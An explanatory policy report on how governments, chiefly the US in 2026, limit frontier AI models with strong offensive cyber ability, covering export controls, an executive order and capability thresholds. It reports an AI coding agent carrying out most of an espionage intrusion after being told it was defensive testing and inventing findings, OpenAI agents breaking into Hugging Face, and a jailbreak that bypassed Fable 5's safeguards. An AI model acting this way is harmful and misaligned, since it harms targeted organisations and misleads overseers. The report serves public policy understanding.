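# Government limits on AI models with strong hacking ability: narrow thresholds or broad controls

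## What governments are trying to limit, and the tools they have

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, can now find flaws in software and write code that exploits them about as well as skilled human specialists. Policymakers call this ability, together with the ability to carry out the steps of an intrusion, offensive cyber capability. Governments have begun to consider who should be allowed to release or use models that have it, and their options range from narrow rules to broad controls. A narrow rule takes effect when a model reaches a defined level of ability, covers specified models or uses, and ends at a set time or when a set condition is met. A broad control gives officials wide power to license, restrict or withdraw whole models. The choice became practical in 2026, when the US government intervened in the release plans of two American developers,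 Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From a flaw to an intrusion

Nearly all software contains mistakes. A mistake that lets an outsider make a program do things its owner never intended is called a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an example from OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to break into. For 27 years, OpenBSD contained a flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine.

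After someone finds a flaw, the next step is usually a proof of concept, a piece of code showing that the bug is real and that an outsider can reach it. This helps whoever has to repair the program, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that it does not show that the bug can be used to do damage. For that, an attacker needs an exploit. Building one means turning the bug into small, dependable abilities called primitives, such as reading a part of memory that should be off limits, and combining them until the attacker can run any code on the machine. Modern programs have defenses that make this harder. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, walls off the memory that holds a web page's objects, and an exploit has to break out of that enclosure before it gives the attacker control of the browser tab.

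In an intrusion, the attacker picks a target, looks for weak points, gets in, keeps a way back and steals or destroys something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this sequence the cyberattack chain. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's own coding agent to carry out most of this chain. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, while people intervened at a few decision points. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The agent also invented some of its findings, so the operators had to check them by hand.

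Progress since then has been quick. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that AI systems could not carry out whole attacks on their own. By April, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), outside testers had concluded from simulated networks that the company's newest model could do so, at least against small and poorly defended networks. The larger change was in exploiting vulnerabilities. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known vulnerabilities, and that the work takes experts a lot of time. A model that can exploit a vulnerability within minutes or hours makes the other 94 per cent or so more worrying.

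### Why attack and defence draw on the same skill

A defender goes through most of the same steps as an attacker. Someone has to find a vulnerability before anyone can repair it, and attacking a repair is often the surest way to learn whether it works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how two versions of the model respond when a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses and instead offers a scanner for affected versions of React. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit so that the user can confirm that a patch works.

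An attacker could type the same request. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did something similar when it got Anthropic's agent to take on the job by describing it as defensive security testing.

Anthropic's system card sorts requests into three classes. The first almost never has an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm, while the second usually does, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Exploit development falls in between because it has legitimate uses, but an offensive use could cause serious harm. It is also the skill that worried Anthropic's testers most, so the line between permitted and forbidden use is hardest to draw for the most dangerous ability.

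Developers also cannot easily leave hacking skill out of a model. Anthropic attributes its model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning. The connection makes sense, because spotting a vulnerability means working out what a program will do in cases its author did not think of, and a good programmer does the same when debugging. OpenAI's specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also suggests this connection. The company did not intend the first preview to be much more skilled than ordinary GPT-5.5, and trained it mainly to refuse less often. A limit on offensive cyber capability therefore tends to restrict the best general-purpose models, along with everything else people use them for.

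### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. Its staff found that the model could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. On 7 April the company announced that it would not make the model generally available. The decision was voluntary, and Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that even its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require it.

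Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. For these partners, it set the classifiers to monitor without blocking.

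The company presented the restriction as temporary for models about as strong as Mythos Preview, though not necessarily for Mythos Preview itself. It wanted to release such models widely once it had safeguards that could catch their most dangerous outputs. By October 2026 it had built a standing system with three tiers of access for security professionals, and it moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

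A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer refusals that was limited at first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The general model stayed on public sale with safeguards. OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", as Anthropic had in effect done for about 50 organisations, and planned to admit thousands of individuals to its wider access programme through identity checks.

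Both companies were talking to officials by then. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos Preview and described it as a step up from earlier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The Trump administration had scrapped the previous administration's AI order on its first day in office. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that it was now weighing a formal government role in vetting new models. Just Security noted that the administration also reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to Glasswing, before it had any rule on who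 could have access. An executive order and export controls followed in June.

### What a rule can act on

A government can limit these models by restricting their weights, access through a company's servers, particular outputs or particular users.

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A rule about weights has to work before publication, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can run open-weight models, whose weights are published, offline and beyond anyone's oversight. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model whose weights it planned to publish within days. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it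 from attempting offensive operations. It lagged well behind the best closed models, but it once completed a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their model weights private and let customers send requests to their servers, so access can be cut off within days or faster. It is unclear whether export controls cover this kind of access, because the US Commerce Department had long advised that using software remotely does not count as exporting it.

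Limits on outputs are more targeted. A classifier can block a customer's request for an exploit while still letting the same customer get help with a spreadsheet. But attackers can get past these limits with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and the limits can also block defenders whose legitimate requests sound alarming.

Limits on users are meant to address the second problem by making access depend on who is making the request. In OpenAI's demonstration, the version for ordinary verified defenders declines to run the React exploit against a live server, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger checks on the customer, runs it. Governments can also draw up lists of approved users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its controls on Anthropic's Mythos for organisations named in an annex to a letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights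 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Such lists can fail to keep others out if the listed organisations or the developer's vendors have weak security, and at least one group obtained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

All of these miss some offensive capability, because it comes from the software around a model and a rule about the model does not cover it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a software pipeline built around a very small model. The combination found all nine weaknesses that the researchers had planted in a program. Without the hand-made components, the same model found none that a crash test could confirm.

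### The tools, from lightest to heaviest

Governments have seven main tools, which differ in how much they demand of a developer.

1. Disclosure obliges a developer to publish what it knows about a model's risks. The draft Great American AI Act would require a report covering risk assessments and safety measures no later than the release of a new frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.
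2. Voluntary testing lets a government body examine a model with the developer's consent. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, reached agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
3. A capability threshold attaches extra duties to a stated level of tested ability. OpenAI's internal policy already works this way, and the company added safeguards around GPT-5.4 as it rated the model "high" for cyber capability.
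4. Staged release gives a model to a small vetted group first and to wider groups later. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, at the government's request, as the Center for American Progress recounts.
5. An export licence requirement forbids a company to supply foreigners without permission. The Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026 through an is-informed letter, which binds a single company at once, as described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
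6. General licensing makes release at home depend on official permission as well. A Senate bill of 2025 comes close, since it would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations without complying with a federal evaluation programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.
7. Prohibition rules out a release altogether. A ban on publishing the weights of certain models was among the options in NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 review by a Commerce Department agency.

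A tool's legal force is a poor guide to its practical effect. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request, then launched it broadly after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress considers this de facto government approval.

### Narrow and broad are matters of degree

How narrow a rule is depends on what triggers it, what it covers, how long it lasts and how much it leaves to officials' judgement.

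The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, has compared several kinds of triggers. Computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger. Tested capability tracks danger better but is harder to establish. A law can also define the harm it is meant to prevent. The draft in *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) refers to a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even with these figures, someone has to predict whether a given model could contribute to such an event.

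Actual rules mix these features. The Senate bill is narrow in that it sets a numerical threshold and its programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but it would cover every model above the threshold, including any with no hacking ability. The June letter named only Anthropic's models but covered every foreign person, and because Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign customers from American ones, it switched the models off for everybody. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns only cyber capability and requests government access for at most 30 days before trusted partners receive a model. It rules out mandatory licensing, but the threshold is classified and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it.

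A law can cover few AI models and still give the government wide discretion over them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would apply to major companies' most advanced models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, suspension or slowdown whenever the government finds an "unacceptable risk" to public safety or national security.

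A broad requirement can also come with weak powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require developers to submit every frontier model to CAISI for testing before release. CAISI could not block a release, however, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The rule's effect on developers would depend largely on how many testers CAISI could hire.

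## What the United States did in 2026

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration's policy was to speed up AI development without guardrails so that the United States would stay ahead of China. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change from that approach. Over the next two months, officials dropped and then revived an executive order, forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a new model. Documents and company statements establish most of what happened, but officials' motives are less certain because much of the information about them comes from unnamed sources.

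### The May draft

In May the White House prepared an executive order that would let the government examine powerful models before their release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it a few hours before. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, cites reports that David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, had raised concerns. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that repeats reporting by CBS and Axios, says Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied the president, but the claim is weakly sourced and the site notes that it is unconfirmed.

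The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Accounts differ on whether this testing would have been mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says it would have been. BGR, a lobbying firm, treats the window as voluntary in both versions, and the only notable changes it found in the final text were the cut to 30 days and a formal role for the Commerce Secretary. BGR is probably right about the draft that Trump turned down, because a lobbying firm would be unlikely to overlook the removal of a legal duty. Other versions may have gone further, since Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes weeks of delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be.

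Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order without changing much of it. The industry's general worry that a voluntary system would later become compulsory also applied to the final version.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Most of the deadlines in the Federal Register text concern cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian government systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches. The order also required the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

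Section 3, which covers new models, gave officials 60 days to set up a process. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides together select the trusted partners that will receive the model early.

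The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that follows the whole process could wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model to the public.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. That clause applies only to Section 3, and a later provision preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

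The administration argued in the order's opening section that advanced AI strengthens the country but also raises new national security considerations, which agencies need to handle together and without "overly burdensome regulation". According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models. The law firm considered the order the most comprehensive step on AI governance of Trump's second term.

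Three days later Trump signed a related memorandum that directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, so the government would be using the same abilities it wanted to examine.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several gaps in the order. It pointed out that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to reveal the risks. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The report also raised the concern that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

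The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this report and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

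### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the signing. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

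The US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguards could stop every jailbreak.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg journalists who saw a copy of the letter and whose report News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day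 that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

Anthropic shut both models down worldwide because it could not tell which users were foreign, but its other models stayed available. Mayer Brown said that extending export controls to AI models, and to providing access to them, was unprecedented. Lawyers and members of Congress have since questioned the legal basis for doing so.

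The two news agencies that saw the letter emphasised different parts of it. Reuters, in an article that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg found that the letter cited laws on civilian technology with intelligence uses but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. These descriptions can both be accurate if Lutnick named a type of risk without giving evidence for it. That would also fit Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), where the company complained that it had received no specific details of the security concern.

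### How serious the jailbreak was

Both sides trace the dispute to Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disagree about what the researchers unlocked.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed administration officials claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If so, anyone who learned the method could have used a public product to do what Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Amazon declined to discuss the matter and told Fox Business only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

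According to Anthropic, the jailbreak exposed nothing unusual. Fable 5 had found some software vulnerabilities, which the company described as minor and already known, and had written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only tasks that its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

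Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the officials' claim, and the company published it under its own name. But Anthropic had a strong interest in the result. Its comparison also covers only what appeared in Amazon's report, so the same method might have produced something worse on a harder target. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the safeguards in place at the time and the improved ones, and considered both extraordinarily strong. CAISI's opinion would be strong evidence against the officials' claim, but the public has it only through Anthropic.

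Officials also objected to Anthropic's behavior. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that it had dismissed the government's first concerns. According to the officials, the company said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said officials had given no details in the first call and had only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

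Fox Business also reported, citing several sources, that the government had told Anthropic the release would be the first test case for the new executive order. If so, officials expected Anthropic to cooperate under an order that imposed no duties on it, and turned to export controls when they thought it had not cooperated.

Anthropic complied with the letter but objected to the standard behind it. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases by every frontier developer would essentially stop. Anthropic still wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts. It said the June action was neither transparent nor based on technical facts.

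### From shutdown to withdrawal

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office asked the department for an explanation in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The office acknowledged that the action concerned only Anthropic but asked what it meant for the rest of the industry.

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June with a second letter, which Axios also saw. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the process in Fortune (2026), saying the department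 had worked for two weeks to protect both American leadership in AI and national security.

The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, even though Amazon's jailbreak concerned Fable 5. This order makes sense if the government cared more about who was using a model than about what the model would refuse to do.

On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that he had withdrawn the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", carried out by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was available only to a set of American organisations at first. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government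 on access for its other partners, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them, so the government kept some influence over the model's distribution after the formal controls ended.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says it stops the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. But it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

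Anthropic made four promises to the government as well:

- Before a broad release of any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, officials will get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help them test.
- The company will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
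- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for official testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The promises are voluntary, but Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply such rules equally to all frontier developers.

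In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified about the letter before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls before Lutnick imposed them and that no such review was required. The executive order, by contrast, requires the NSA director to consult several other officials to decide whether a model is covered.

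### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced its next model series, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the same day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. Only a small group of trusted partners could use GPT-5.6 at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company limited the release at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and what the models could do. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

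Further details come from unnamed sources. Axios had reported a day earlier that two White House offices made the request, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that week and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. One source said the government intervened because of GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration had decided to intervene more in general.

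OpenAI's test results give some support to this comparison. Its flagship model, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits, while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "critical", the top level of cyber risk in its internal policy. The company said that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases, in addition to the government's request.

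It is unclear who had the final say over the partners. Axios described them as government-approved, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios' *Scoop* reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had given the company a green light. An unnamed White House official rejected the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

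The official's statement agrees with the text of the executive order. Still, Fable 5 was off the market under a Commerce Department letter when OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain its cooperation.

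Google said in July that it had similarly given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration would not disclose the final version's contents or when companies would begin using it.

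White House staff went through the evaluation framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller firms. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three sources who said the government did not plan to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Asked about this, the official replied that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" the document to everyone.

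Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. It exempts open-weight models. The sources said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

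Under the order, a model is covered if it crosses a threshold of tested cyber ability. This reported definition, based on national security risk, could also cover a model with no special hacking skill, such as one unusually good at biology. If the sources described the document correctly, officials replaced a fairly narrow trigger with a wider and vaguer one while putting the order into effect. The classified threshold may still narrow the definition, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

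The sources said that models under the 30-day review would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the government would review them together. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the finished product, and companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, also citing unnamed sources, had reported that the new process was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way.

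It was also unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. Companies have no legal duty to join, but they want to be in the government's "good graces", one person familiar with the discussions told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The secrecy drew criticism. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described complaints from smaller AI labs and a wider worry that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The White House had not published it by the next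 day, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, or by mid-October. By then, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, was describing the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

The NSA may want access to more models than the framework covers. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme.

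### Autumn: an accord, a task force and mixed signals

By September the leaders of the largest AI companies were asking for more government involvement than the president wanted. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei cited the attack in an essay calling for slower development, and Altman publicly agreed. Trump responded on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. As proof, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He was probably referring to the June export controls. If so, he was defending them as a matter of personal judgement, while Lutnick had justified them by the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

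Two weeks later Trump and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology. Trump presented it as an agreement by the companies to "self-police" AI development (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names a second head, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and antitrust agency. Members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the task force would consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups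 and religious organisations (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*).

The task force had started work by 16 October, with a 120-day deadline. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its tone was harsher than that of the June order, which had only invited companies to cooperate.

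Trump softened his language on AI guardrails in November. In September he had said that AI needed no guardrails beyond a strong president. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported on 9 November that he had described AI's risks as manageable and signalled openness to guardrails. This does not imply support for a licensing law, because voluntary testing would also fit his new position.

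At the start of December, the task force had about two months left. Reviews of new models were still voluntary under the June order. Developers depended on officials to tell them whether a model had crossed the classified threshold, and the Commerce Department had not given up its claim that it could restrict a model by letter.

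## The case for narrow rules and capability thresholds

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to work within limits that nobody had written down in advance. Supporters of narrow rules object more to the lack of written rules than to limits themselves. They accept that some models are too good at hacking to go on public sale right away, but they want the government to act only on models that pass a defined level of hacking ability, for a fixed time, and through a published process that is the same for every company.

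### Who wants narrow rules

OpenAI is the most prominent supporter of narrow rules and capability thresholds. When it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it said it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases". Less than three weeks later, its chief global affairs officer warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that "an undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent safety regime.

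OpenAI had already described the law it would like in its blueprint for a federal framework, published on 2 June. CAISI would test models before release but could not block them. Testing would be "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems" and would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. The law would state when a new version of a tested model needs testing again, and developers would publish the findings and explain how they responded. OpenAI would be subject to this law, so its preference for an evaluator without a veto is unsurprising. The trigger for testing is also looser than "narrowly targeted" suggests, because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the blueprint never defines "severe risk", a term on which the testing, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend.

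Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a less self-interested argument. His *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, published in May, called for a "structured, publicly legible, and clearly bounded role for the state". He reasons that companies that maintain software almost always want its flaws fixed, while governments sometimes keep flaws secret so that their spies can use them. An agency with sole power over releases would therefore be tempted to hoard the best models, leaving everyone else's software less secure. The argument applies most strongly to the NSA, an intelligence agency that decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers. Ball notes, however, that the United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose.

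Ball also developed a voluntary version with Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) suggest that developers give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If published tests showed a serious danger, CAISI would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect civilian networks. CISA could then use an existing emergency fund to help local governments and private organisations find and fix weaknesses.

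Others reached a similar position after the Commerce Department's letter. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, believes the danger is real. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he wants officials who switch a model off to apply "a stated threshold", explain their decision in writing, and submit it to independent checks and possible challenge. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect some government review to be necessary, but doubt that a process with "unknown standards, obscure rules, and contested legal authority" will make anyone safer. They share the worry that broad licensing would hold back American companies.

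These writers disagree about whether testing should be compulsory and who should do it. Ball doubts that CAISI could handle testing alone on a budget of less than $10 million, and would like private organizations licensed and overseen by the government to check developers' claims.

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would help with a gap in checks before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that such checks do nothing about a model that a company is already using internally. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it.

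### Where the line would go

The closest thing to an agreed definition of dangerous hacking ability comes from AI companies' internal policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most of its members' policies contain versions of the same two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. The Forum sees "an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community" supporting these thresholds. It was describing company practice, not proposing a law, but legislators would probably start with this wording.

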